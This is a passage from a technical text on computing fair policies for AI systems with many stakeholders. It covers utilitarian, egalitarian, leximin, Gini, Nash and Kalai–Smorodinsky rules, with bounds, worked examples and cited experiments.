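The designers add the $n$ reward functions, give the total to an ordinary planner and run it once. The number of parties affects only the addition, because the planning problem is no larger than it would be for a single party. For a million parties and a world model with 100 states and 4 actions, the designers need 400 million additions, which take about a second on a laptop.

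In the running example, the total utilities are 12 for P1, 6 for P2, 4 for P3 and 11 for P4, so the utilitarian policy is P1. Party 1 gets its ideal and the other two parties get nothing. The result depends on the units used for each party's utility. Multiplying party 1's utilities by 0.8 would make P4 win by 9.8 to 9.6.

Guaranteeing each party a minimum makes the result less lopsided. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) maximises total reward subject to every group receiving at least a set amount. In the running example, a minimum of 1 for everyone changes the choice from P1 to P4 and lowers the total only from 12 to 11. A plain planner is not enough once there are minimums, so the designers need the methods described below for the egalitarian rule.

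### Estimating the sum from a sample of parties

Adding a million reward functions is easy, but collecting them may not be. The utilitarian rule needs only their average, which a random sample of parties can estimate. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the designers average the rewards of $m$ randomly chosen parties. For any one state and action, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the probability of an error above $\varepsilon$ at no more than $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. There are $SA$ such averages to get right, and all of them are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

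$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2SA/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives a sample of 485 parties. The estimated average utility is then also off by at most 0.1 for every policy at once, so the policy that looks best on the sample comes within 0.2 of the best possible average. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 485 parties are enough whether the population is ten thousand or a million. Reducing the error to 0.01, however, takes about 48,400 parties.

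The bound assumes that no party has much more at stake than the others. If one party in 10,000 can receive rewards of up to 10,000 while the others can receive at most 1, that party can account for half of the sum, and a sample of 485 parties will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. The bound also requires a random sample, so it does not apply to a survey of volunteers.

Measurement errors are another problem, because a larger sample does not average them out if they are all in the same direction. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied language-model training data in which AI simulators predict which of two answers each person would prefer. This is cheaper than asking people, but the simulators are more accurate for some people than for others, which can leave some preferences poorly represented. Ding and colleagues therefore worked out whom to ask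 directly on a limited budget. When they gave priority to a designated group and to poorly represented individuals, human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap in predictive utility between training on only simulated labels and training on only true labels.

### A linear program for the egalitarian policy

A fixed sum of rewards won't do for the egalitarian rule, because a different party may be worst off under each policy. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as a linear program over occupancy measures. With a disagreement point added, the program is

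$$\max_{x,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R_i(s,a) - d_i \ge t \;\text{ for every party } i,$$

together with the flow equations and any safety constraint. The variable $t$ is a floor under everyone's gain, and the solver raises it as far as it can. Compared with planning for one party, the program has one more variable and $n$ more constraints. Zhang and Shah, in *Fairness in multi-agent sequential decision-making*, had earlier used a linear program to protect the worst-off of several agents.

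The egalitarian policy usually has to randomise, but only in a few states. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, and a corner of this one has at most $S+n$ nonzero variables. One of these is normally $t$, and each state the system visits needs at least one action, so at most $n-1$ extra actions remain across all states. With three parties, even a model with a million states has an egalitarian policy that chooses at random in at most two of them.

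In the running example, the program chooses probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_4$ for the four policies and maximises $t$ subject to

$$12p_1 + 6p_4 \ge t, \qquad 6p_2 + 4p_4 \ge t, \qquad 4p_3 + p_4 \ge t.$$

The best lottery uses P2, P3 and P4 with probabilities 4/31, 15/31 and 12/31. Each party then gets exactly 72/31, or about 2.32. No lottery can give every party more, because every achievable point satisfies the earlier inequality $u_1 + 12u_2 + 18u_3 \le 72$. If everyone gets at least $t$, the left-hand side is at least $31t$, so $t$ cannot exceed 72/31.

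The egalitarian policy lowers the total to 6.97, compared with 12 under the utilitarian policy, and the parties are equal only in expectation. If the system draws a policy once and keeps it, there is a 15/31 probability that it follows P3 and parties 1 and 2 get nothing. A regulator who insisted on a deterministic policy would have to settle for P4, which leaves party 3 with 1.

Sampling doesn't work for the egalitarian rule. Suppose that one of 10,000 households loses its power under a policy that suits all the others. Leaving that household out of a survey changes the average by at most 1/10,000, but the household alone determines the minimum. A random sample of 485 households has a less than 5 per cent chance of including it, and the designers would have to survey 9,500 to have a 95 per cent chance.

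A sample can still limit how many parties fall below the floor. With 100 states and 4 actions, the program has 301 free variables (400 entries of $x$, minus 100 flow equations, plus $t$), so at most 301 of the sampled parties are needed to determine the solution. If the designers draw one more party, it can fall below the floor only if it is one of the parties, at most 301, that determine the solution for the enlarged sample. Each of the $m+1$ parties is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the probability that the new party falls below the floor is at most $301/(m+1)$. A sample of 6,019 therefore leaves, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the population below the floor, although the calculation does not limit how far below it they fall.

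### A repeated game that needs only a planner

The linear program requires writing out the whole world model as equations. Many planners, including those based on reinforcement learning, can find a good policy for only one reward function at a time. Such a planner can still compute the egalitarian policy by playing a repeated game against an imaginary opponent.

The opponent puts weights on the parties, adding up to 1, and tries to make the weighted average of their utilities low. Against a fixed policy, the opponent would put all the weight on the worst-off party, so the lowest weighted average equals the smallest utility. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the current weights, and the opponent then shifts weight toward the parties that did badly. At the end, the designers take an even lottery over the policies from all the rounds. Suppose utilities, or gains if there is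 a disagreement point, lie between 0 and 1. Every party starts with weight 1, and after each round the opponent multiplies party $i$'s weight by $e^{-\eta u_i}$, where $u_i$ is the party's utility or gain from that round's policy and $\eta$ is a step size. Before each round, the opponent divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

We can find how many rounds $T$ are enough by tracking the total weight $W$, which starts at $n$. Let $v$ be the largest floor that any policy can guarantee.

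1. The egalitarian policy would give every party at least $v$, so its weighted average is at least $v$ whatever the weights are. The planner's policy does at least as well.
2. By a lemma of Hoeffding's, each round therefore multiplies $W$ by at most $e^{-\eta v + \eta^2/8}$, and after $T$ rounds $W \le n\,e^{-\eta vT + \eta^2T/8}$.
3. $W$ is at least as large as the weight of the party with the smallest accumulated utility $L_{\min}$, which is $e^{-\eta L_{\min}}$.

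Combining the last two steps and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{L_{\min}}{T} \ge v - \frac{\ln n}{\eta T} - \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left-hand side is what the worst-off party gets from the final lottery. The step size $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln n/T}$ minimises the loss, which is then $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. To bring the loss down to $\varepsilon$, the designers need about

$$T = \frac{\ln n}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

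solves.

| Parties | Solves for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Solves for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 11,513 |
| 1,000 | 345 | 34,539 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 69,078 |

Going from ten parties to a million multiplies the number of solves by only six, whereas the grid map of the frontier grows exponentially with the number of parties. Making the error ten times smaller, however, takes a hundred times as many solves. For a small model and a few parties, the linear program is better because it is exact.

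In the running example, dividing all utilities by 12 puts them between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives 55 rounds with $\eta = 0.4$. The weights start equal, and the planner chooses P1. Party 1's weight then drops by a third, and the planner switches to P4 for eight rounds. By then party 3, which gets little from P4, has over 60 per cent of the weight, and the planner starts to alternate between P3 and P4. Over the 55 rounds, it chooses P1 and P2 once each, P3 22 times and P4 31 times. A uniform lottery over these 55 choices gives the parties expected utilities of $(3.60, 2.36, 2.16)$ in the original units. The smallest, 2.16, is close to the optimum of 2.32 and well above the 1.12 that the bound guarantees.

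Each round still involves every party, because the opponent's choice depends on all $n$ utilities. With 400 state–action pairs and a million parties, computing them takes 400 million multiplications per round, or about 280 billion over 691 rounds. One computer can manage that, but not with a billion states. If every party's reward is a weighted sum of the same few basic rewards, each utility takes only a few multiplications once the planner has evaluated the basic ones.

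When the parties are overlapping groups, Eaton and colleagues avoid listing them all by using an optimiser that finds the worst-treated group directly. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, such as being over 65 or living in a city, define about a million intersections, and a policy that treats each characteristic fairly on its own may still treat an intersection badly. For groups defined by combining characteristics, they proved that their method works efficiently even in large world models, provided that the planner can solve those models for a single reward. For arbitrary groups, they have an algorithm that converges to the right answer, but without a polynomial bound on its running time. It did well in their experiments on simulated networks.

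The answer is a lottery over up to $T$ policies, any of which may be terrible for somebody. For cases where a single run matters, Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy for its own shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy can't offset a shortfall under another. In the running example, if every policy in the lottery had to meet the floor, the lottery could use only P4 of the four policies, and the floor would drop from 2.32 to 1. If only averages matter, the designers can instead average the occupancy measures of the $T$ policies and derive one randomising policy from the result, so the verifier has only one policy to check.

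Running the planner once more with good weights cannot replace the lottery, because several policies can tie under those weights. In the running example, the egalitarian solution's weights are proportional to 1, 12 and 18, and P2, P3 and P4 all score 72 under them. If the planner breaks the tie by choosing P2, parties 1 and 3 get nothing. *FairDICE* (2025) gives a two-action example of the same problem under the Nash rule, where every policy is optimal for the final weights.

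### Ties above the minimum, and leximin

The egalitarian rule maximises only the smallest gain, so its policy can be inefficient. Suppose a fourth party joins the running example, a patient whom none of the four policies helps. The smallest gain is now 0 under every lottery, so every lottery counts as egalitarian. The solver may return the even lottery over P1 and P2, although P4 improves on it. Mandal and Gan list efficiency as one of four conditions that a measure of fairness should meet, and show that the minimum fails it. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, give a similar warning about Chebyshev scalarisation, a related method that minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable values.

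One more linear program restores efficiency. After finding the highest floor $t^*$, the designers maximise the total gain subject to everyone getting at least $t^*$. The result is efficient because any policy that improved on it for one party without hurting another would have a higher total. It may still be unfair. With the fourth party present, $t^*$ is 0 because of a patient whom nobody could help, and the second program picks P1, which leaves parties 2 and 3 with nothing.

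The leximin rule protects them. It maximises the smallest gain, then the second smallest among the policies that achieve this, and so on. In the example the fourth party gets 0 and the other three get 72/31 each, as before. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, describe a procedure with $n$ successive programs. The $k$-th maximises the sum of the $k$ smallest utilities, while constraints keep the sums from the earlier programs at least as high as before. A sum of the smallest utilities doesn't look linear, because it depends on their order, but it equals

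$$\max_y \Big(k\,y - \sum_i \max(0,\; y - u_i)\Big),$$

which a linear program can express with $n+1$ extra variables for each $k$. The last program has $n(n+1)$ of them. That is 110 for ten parties and about a million for 1,000 parties, who also need a thousand programs instead of one.

Hartman and colleagues proved that, if no utility is negative, repeated calls to a solver for weighted sums are enough to find the leximin lottery in time polynomial in $n$. The solver can be approximate. If it always reaches at least 90 per cent of the best weighted sum, the resulting lottery is at least as good, in the leximin order, as any other lottery with each party's utility reduced to 90 per cent. This is useful for large world models, where exact planning is often infeasible.

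Generalised Gini welfare, a less absolute alternative, sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so every party counts but the worst-off counts most. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, favour it because it always yields an efficient policy and rewards transfers from better-off to worse-off parties. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the best policy in the running example is P4, which scores 2.83, against 2.32 for the egalitarian lottery and 2 for P1. Designers have to choose the weights, and their choice affects which policy is best.

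### Training one system for its worst-off users

Large systems learn their policies by trial and error, and training usually produces the last policy rather than a lottery over all the earlier ones. But the guarantee for the repeated game covers only the average over the rounds. In the running example, the planner keeps switching between P3 and P4, and neither policy alone gives everyone 2.16.

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, change the game so that the last policy is good too. They reward the opponent for spreading its weights and the planner for randomising, which stops both from jumping between extremes. For small world models and exact evaluation, they prove that the policy and the weights converge with these rewards. The rewards introduce a small bias, which shrinks as they are made smaller.

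The experiments compared two new methods with training on the average score, using simulated traffic lights at a four-road intersection. The parties were either the four roads or their 16 lanes, and each party's score was the negative of its total waiting time, averaged over 32 runs and five repetitions of the training. With four roads and symmetric traffic, the worst-off road scored −2,774 under average training and −1,387 under the simpler new method. It scored −1,160 under the other new method, which also gives extra weight to parties whose rewards tend to move with those of the worst-off. With 16 lanes and asymmetric traffic, the worst-off lane scored −27,499 under average training and −15,043 under the better of the two new methods. The convergence proof covers only the simpler method.

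The new methods also needed less computation than their predecessor from *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which runs a long training procedure for every change of weights. For the 16 lanes, training took 356 minutes with the simpler new method and 1,125 with the older one. The simpler method took only 87 minutes for four roads with asymmetric traffic. A rival method that always trains on the currently worst-off party slowed down about as much with 16 lanes, so the weight updates probably don't cause the slowdown.

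*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applied the egalitarian rule to language models, training one model to satisfy both a majority that wanted positive answers and a minority that wanted short ones. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared three ways of training one model for many groups. The model answers survey questions, a separate predictor for each group scores every answer by how well it matches that group's opinions, and the server combines the scores into one reward. The server can use the average score, the lowest score, or adaptive weights that are higher for groups with low recent scores, much like the opponent's weights in the repeated game. Each option takes a single training run on one graphics processor.

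The table shows the worst-off group's score after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The groups are countries in the first two tasks and US demographic groups in the third.

| Task | Model | Average | Lowest score | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict opinion shares, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
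| Rank answers, countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Rank answers, US groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

Adaptive weights raised the lowest score more than training on the lowest score did in seven of the nine rows, and in two rows even the plain average did marginally better. When Gemma learned to rank answers for countries, training on the lowest score left the worst-off country at 0.420, below the 0.434 it had before any training. Adaptive weights had their largest gain over averaging, 28 per cent, in the same row. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found something similar in one of its tests, where training on the lowest score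 made the groups' scores almost equal but left the worst-off group at about 0.28, compared with 0.31 for adaptive weights.

One likely reason is that training on the lowest score uses information about only one group at a time, which may make the model worse for the others. Another is that Srewa and colleagues combine the scores question by question. The lowest score may come from a different country on each question, so raising it is not the same as raising the average score of the country that does worst overall. In the running example, maximising the expected value of the lowest utility in each draw would select P4 and leave party 3 with a utility of 1, while maximising the lowest expected utility gives every party 2.32.

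These experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, and the scores measure agreement with predicted opinions rather than with people's own answers. The results are also much closer for US groups than for countries. In the ranking task, adaptive weights beat averaging for the worst-off group by only 0.006 with Gemma, and Gemma's worst-off group scored slightly higher (0.318) after ordinary fine-tuning on the most common answers.

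## Computing the Nash policy

The repeated game for the egalitarian policy keeps shifting weight toward whoever is doing badly. A similar procedure finds the Nash policy, with one single-objective solve per round, but it sets each party's weight in inverse proportion to that party's current gain.

Mandal and Gan support this policy with a proof that, if every state offers at least four actions, only the product of utilities and measures that rank policies identically meet all four of their fairness conditions. The result depends mostly on one condition, which requires the comparison of two policies to depend only on the ratio between each party's utilities under them. Someone who cares about absolute losses may reject that condition, because it treats a fall from 200 to 100 as no worse than a fall from 2 to 1.

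### From a product to a sum of logarithms

The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1, so subtracting $d_i$ from every entry of $R_i$ lowers party $i$'s utility by $d_i$ under every policy. Designers can do this first to make the disagreement point zero. From here on, $u_i$ is party $i$'s gain.

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the policy with the largest product of gains also has the largest sum of their logarithms. The program, which Mandal and Gan also use, is

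$$\max_x\; \sum_{i=1}^n \ln\Big(\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R_i(s,a)\Big),$$

subject to the flow equations and any safety constraint. A product of linear functions is generally not concave, but the logarithm of a linear function is, and so is a sum of such logarithms. A solver therefore can't get stuck at a local peak, because a policy that no small change improves is the best one overall.

The optimal gains are also unique. If two different vectors of gains both maximized the sum of logarithms, an even lottery over them would have a higher sum than either. Several policies may still produce the optimal gains.

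Like the egalitarian policy, the Nash policy usually randomises. In the two-action example from *FairDICE*, the actions are worth $(1,4)$ and $(3,1)$ to two parties. If the system takes the second action with probability $q$, the product of the parties' expected payoffs is $(1+2q)(4-3q)$, which is largest at $q = 5/12$. The parties then get 1.83 and 2.75 on average.

### Finding a policy that gives everyone something

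The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the calculation has to start from a policy under which every party gains. Economists often assume that such a policy exists. For example, *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) considers only agreements that give everyone a positive utility. An AI system's stakeholders may have no such agreement.

The egalitarian program's highest floor, $t^*$, is positive exactly when some policy gives everyone a gain. Designers don't need to find $t^*$ precisely, because they can start from any policy with a positive floor. If $t^*$ is negative, every policy leaves somebody worse off than no deal. If $t^*$ is zero, every policy that harms nobody has a product of gains equal to zero, so designers can't use the Nash rule to choose among them.

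In that last case, at least one party can't gain unless another loses. If each party had a policy that helped it and harmed nobody, an even lottery over those $n$ policies would give everyone a positive gain, and $t^*$ would not be zero. Designers can find the parties that can't gain with $n$ linear programs, each of which maximises one party's gain while keeping the others' gains at zero or above. They can then hold those parties' gains at zero and maximise the product of the other parties' gains. If the running example includes the patient whom none of the four policies helps, the patient gets 0 and the other three parties get what they would have got without the patient.

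When no policy leaves anyone below zero, the designers can start more simply by running the planner once for each party and taking an even lottery over the $n$ results. This gives every party at least $1/n$ of its ideal gain. In the running example, the lottery is over P1, P2 and P3 and is worth $(4, 2, 1.33)$.

### The Frank–Wolfe method

In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method that replaces a curved objective with a linear one, which a planner can handle. The linear objective has the same slope as the curved one at the current point. The slope of $\ln u_i$ is $1/u_i$, so for the Nash policy the method runs as follows.

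1. Compute each party's current gain $u_i$ and give that party the weight $1/u_i$.
2. Run the planner once on the reward function $\sum_i R_i/u_i$, and let $v_i$ be party $i$'s gain under the policy it returns.
3. Compute $\sum_i v_i/u_i$, and stop if this exceeds $n$ by no more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, move part of the way to the new policy by replacing the occupancy measure $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha x'$, where $x'$ belongs to the new policy, and go back to step 1.

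In the running example, P4 is a possible start because it gives every party something. Its gains are $(6,4,1)$, so the weights are $(1/6, 1/4, 1)$. Under these weights P1 scores 2, P2 scores 1.5, P3 scores 4 and P4 scores 3, and the planner returns P3. A lottery that puts probability $\alpha$ on P3 and the rest on P4 has the product

$$6(1-\alpha)\cdot 4(1-\alpha)\cdot(1+3\alpha),$$

which is largest at $\alpha = 1/9$. The gains are now $(5.33, 3.56, 1.33)$ and the weights $(3/16, 9/32, 3/4)$. P1 scores 2.25, P2 scores 1.69, and P3 and P4 both score exactly 3. No policy scores more than $n = 3$, so the method stops after two solves. The Nash policy is a lottery with probability 8/9 on P4 and 1/9 on P3.

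The parties' gains add up to 10.2, compared with 12 under the utilitarian policy and 6.97 under the egalitarian one. The total is higher than under the egalitarian policy, but party 3 gains less than the 2.32 it would get there. Starting from the even lottery over P1, P2 and P3 leads to the same answer with one more solve, because the first step goes all the way to P4.

Searching for the best $\alpha$ needs no planning, because gains change in proportion as the two occupancy measures mix. Fixed step sizes are riskier. A standard choice is $\alpha = 2/(k+2)$ in round $k$, counting from 0, which makes the first step equal to 1. In the example, the method would jump straight to P3, where parties 1 and 2 get nothing and their weights become infinite. Zhao and Freund (2020), in *Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization*, give a formula that avoids this:

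$$\alpha = \min\Big\{\frac{G}{D(G+D)},\,1\Big\}, \qquad G = \sum_i \frac{v_i}{u_i} - n, \qquad D = \sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\frac{v_i}{u_i}-1\Big)^2}.$$

At P4, $G$ is 1 and $D$ is 3.32, so the step is 0.07. This is safe, but shorter than the best step of 0.11.

The planner can be a reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses the same loop to optimise a different concave objective in warehouses. Each call to the planner trains a neural network, and the final occupancy measure gives a single randomising policy.

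### The stopping test

The number $n$ in step 3 comes from the condition for an optimum. Let $u^*$ be the Nash gains and $u$ any other achievable vector. The achievable set is convex, so the system can move a small distance from $u^*$ toward $u$. The sum of logarithms then changes at the rate $\sum_i (u_i - u_i^*)/u_i^*$. This rate can't be positive, because $u^*$ is already the best point, and so

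$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{u_i}{u_i^*} \le n \quad\text{for every achievable } u.$$

Before the method reaches the optimum, the amount by which the score exceeds $n$ limits the remaining error. A logarithm never rises above its tangent, so $\ln u_i^* - \ln u_i \le u_i^*/u_i - 1$. Adding this up over the parties gives

$$\sum_i \ln u_i^* - \sum_i \ln u_i \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{u_i^*}{u_i} - n \;\le\; G.$$

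The last step holds because the planner found the policy with the highest weighted score, so $u^*$ can't score higher. The designers can therefore bound their distance from the optimum without knowing where it is.

An error in a sum of logarithms can be converted into a percentage, which is easier to interpret. The geometric mean of the ratios $u_i^*/u_i$ is at most their ordinary average, which is at most $1 + G/n$. The Nash policy's geometric-mean gain therefore exceeds the current policy's by a fraction of at most $G/n$. At P4 this bound is 33 per cent, while the true difference is 1.8 per cent, so the test may keep the method running after the policy is good enough.

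The bound also relies on the planner finding the true maximum. A reinforcement-learning run may miss a better policy, which would make the computed $G$ too small and stop the method early. A designer who wants a guaranteed bound then needs a separate upper limit on the score any policy could reach.

### What the Nash policy guarantees each party

The same inequality guarantees each party a minimum gain under the Nash policy. If no policy leaves a party below zero, every term in $\sum_i u_i/u_i^*$ is at least 0, so no single term can exceed $n$. Mandal and Gan conclude that the Nash policy gives each party at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the egalitarian policy, which they call the max-min policy. Their proof holds for a comparison with any other policy, so each party also gets at least $1/n$ of its ideal gain. In the running example, party 3 gets exactly that minimum, 1.33 out of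 4.

Mandal and Gan show with a one-state example that the bound can't be improved. Action $a$ gives party 1 almost nothing and everyone else 1. Action $b$ gives everyone the same small amount $\delta$. The egalitarian policy always takes $b$. When $\delta$ is tiny, the Nash policy takes $a$ with probability close to $(n-1)/n$ because the other parties gain so much from it. Party 1 then gets about $\delta/n$.

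A guaranteed third of one's ideal is worth having when there are three parties, but with a thousand parties the guarantee falls to 0.1 per cent. Each party could expect as much if the system picked one party at random and served only that party. Designers who need a meaningful minimum for every party should add it as a constraint.

Large groups have better protection. Dividing the inequality by $n$ shows that the average of $u_i/u_i^*$ is at most 1 under any alternative policy. So no alternative could double the gains of more than half the parties, or multiply the gains of more than a tenth of them by ten. If a group makes up a fifth of the parties, an alternative could multiply its members' gains by at most five on average. These limits don't depend on the total number of parties.

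### How many solves it takes

Zhao and Freund proved a bound on the number of rounds for objectives of this kind. With their step size, the method brings $G$ down to $\varepsilon$ after at most about

$$5.3\,(\delta_0+n)\ln(10.6\,\delta_0) + \frac{24\,n^2}{\varepsilon}$$

solves, where $\delta_0$ is the starting policy's error in the sum of logarithms. The even lottery over the parties' own best policies gives everyone at least $1/n$ of the ideal gain, so for that start $\delta_0$ is at most $n \ln n$. To get the geometric mean within 10 per cent of the optimum, the designers can set $\varepsilon = 0.1n$, and the second term becomes $240n$.

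| Parties | Most solves needed, within 10 per cent | Most solves needed, within 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,400 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 49,000 | 265,000 |
| 1,000 | 709,000 | 2.9 million |

The bound grows slightly faster than the number of parties, whereas the bound for the egalitarian game grows only with the logarithm of that number. If each solve takes 2.5 seconds, as in Forejt and colleagues' largest team-formation model, the solves needed for 10 per cent accuracy would take at most 2.3 hours for ten parties and about three weeks for a thousand. The grid map of the frontier could take far longer than three weeks for only ten parties.

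The table gives worst cases, but the running example took two solves. The bound applies when no policy leaves anyone below zero. If some policies do, the designers have to add a constraint that rules them out and use a planner that can handle it.

The Nash objective is hard to optimize when gains are near zero. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) proves that for smooth objectives, the error of Frank–Wolfe over occupancy measures after $k$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/k$, multiplied by a constant that measures how sharply the objective curves. But the curvature of $\ln u_i$ is $1/u_i^2$, which grows without limit as the gain $u_i$ approaches zero and is 10,000 times as large at a gain of 0.01 as at a gain of 1. Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani (2021) had to modify the objective for this reason in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Matching Markets via Nash Bargaining*. In *Nash-Bargaining-Based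 Models for Matching Markets*, Hosseini and Vazirani (2021) instead proved minimum gains for every participant, much like the $1/n$ guarantee, and used them to limit the slopes.

Zhao and Freund's analysis does not require the curvature to be bounded. It uses the fact that multiplying every gain by the same number only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms. A bad starting point then has a limited effect. For example, a party that starts with a millionth of its Nash gain adds only $\ln 10^6$, or about 14, to $\delta_0$.

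High accuracy is a bigger problem, because cutting the error to a tenth can take ten times as many solves. *A Newton Frank-Wolfe Method for Constrained Self-Concordant Minimization* (2020) notes that the plain method can't do better than this for smooth objectives in general. One cause is that each step only shrinks a poor early policy's share of the mixture and never removes it entirely. The method tends to zigzag when the optimum lies on the boundary, as the Nash point always does because it is efficient.

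Wolfe later proposed "away steps", which reduce the share of a bad policy directly and can remove it. Zhao (2023), in *New Analysis of An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers*, proved that with these steps the error shrinks by at least a constant factor over time, so each extra digit of accuracy takes a similar number of rounds. After each solve, designers can also re-optimise the lottery over all the policies found so far. This is a small concave problem that requires no planning, and the best lottery never needs more than $n$ policies.

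### Interior-point methods for small world models

If the designers can write out the whole world model as equations, they can use an interior-point method to solve the logarithmic program directly, without thousands of solves. The method moves through the inside of the polytope, using both the slope and the curvature of the objective, and solves one system of linear equations at each step. A few dozen steps are usually enough, and each extra digit of accuracy adds a few more.

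The $n$ logarithms add little work when there are far fewer parties than states, so one run takes about as long as solving a single party's planning problem with an interior-point method. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 parties, a laptop finishes in well under a second. For small models, Frank–Wolfe is therefore the second choice, as the repeated game was for the egalitarian policy.

### Experiments with Nash welfare

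Engineers already apply the Nash rule to large numbers of parties in simpler settings. Hall and colleagues list Internet traffic among the successful uses of proportional fairness, which is the Nash rule with a disagreement point of zero. Hosseini and Vazirani used Frank–Wolfe to match up to 20,000 agents with goods in minutes on an ordinary PC. Each linear step was a matching problem, for which they had a very fast algorithm. A large $n$ therefore need not be an obstacle, but each step would take much longer with a planner for a complicated world model.

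Experiments with planning involve far fewer parties. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) simulated a taxi that serves several routes, with one objective per route, and a collector that gathers gold, gems and swords. They maximised the Nash welfare of what each run delivers, which is harder than maximising the Nash welfare of expected utilities. Their method achieved higher Nash welfare than the best fixed weights a grid search found. No fixed weights led the taxi to serve every route. Learning slowed as they added routes, probably because the table of values to learn grows with the number of objectives.

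The collector example also shows why independence from units matters. With equal rewards, the fixed-weight version mostly ignored swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. The Nash version collected a similar mix both times. It was only approximately independent of units, however, because Fan and colleagues added a small constant to each total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

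*FairDICE* computes a Nash policy for expected utilities from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so it suits systems that can't safely experiment. One test used 300 recorded runs of a random walker in a building with three goals, each of which rewarded a different party. The utilitarian policy favoured the nearest goal and produced a total reward of 0.086. The Nash policy produced 0.082, about 5 per cent less, but divided it almost equally among the parties. On Jain's index, which is 1 for perfect equality and 1/3 if one of three parties gets everything, the Nash policy scored 0.996 and the utilitarian policy 0.5. The Nash policy also divided its visits evenly in a version with eight goals, the largest number of objectives in these tests.

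The same work includes six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. The rival methods trained a network that accepts any weights, then tried 30 settings of the weights for two objectives, or 50 for three, and kept the one with the highest Nash welfare. Without a search, *FairDICE* did about as well as the best of the 30 settings or better. The saving was modest because trying another setting takes only a few test runs and no retraining. It would grow with the number of objectives, since *FairDICE* adds only one parameter for each.

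Learning from recorded data changes the resulting policy slightly, because *FairDICE* penalises policies that stray from the data. In the two-action example, the exact Nash policy takes the first action 58 per cent of the time. If that action makes up 70 per cent of the data, *FairDICE*'s policy takes it 66 per cent of the time.

Recent work has not gone much beyond these numbers of parties. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) tested up to three parties with up to five objectives each. They used the Nash product to score sets of solutions that other algorithms had found, rather than to compute a policy. The case for the direct route in a planning problem with hundreds of parties therefore rests mainly on the proved bounds and the results from matching markets.

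## Computing the Kalai–Smorodinsky policy

In the running example, party 2 gets 59 per cent of its ideal gain under the Nash policy, and party 3 gets only 33 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky policy gives every party the same percentage of its ideal gain. To compute it, the designers need to know each party's ideal, so they have to plan for every party separately before looking for a compromise.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the rule in 1975 as an alternative to the Nash rule, under which a party can lose when a new option appears. Suppose two parties have a disagreement point of $(0,0)$ and can mix policies worth $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.75,0.75)$. The Nash rule selects $(0.75,0.75)$. If a policy worth $(1,0.7)$ becomes available, the Nash rule selects that instead. Party 2 then drops from 0.75 to 0.7, although no option has disappeared and both ideals are still 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky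 rule gives each party 0.75 before the new policy is added and 0.77 afterward.

For two parties with ideal gains scaled to 1, Steinerberger (2026) proved in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are never more than about 0.37 apart in straight-line distance. They are furthest apart when the parties can mix policies worth $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,1)$. The Nash rule then selects $(0.5,1)$, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party two thirds. The utilitarian outcome can be 0.71 away from either of these outcomes.

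### One solve per party, then one program

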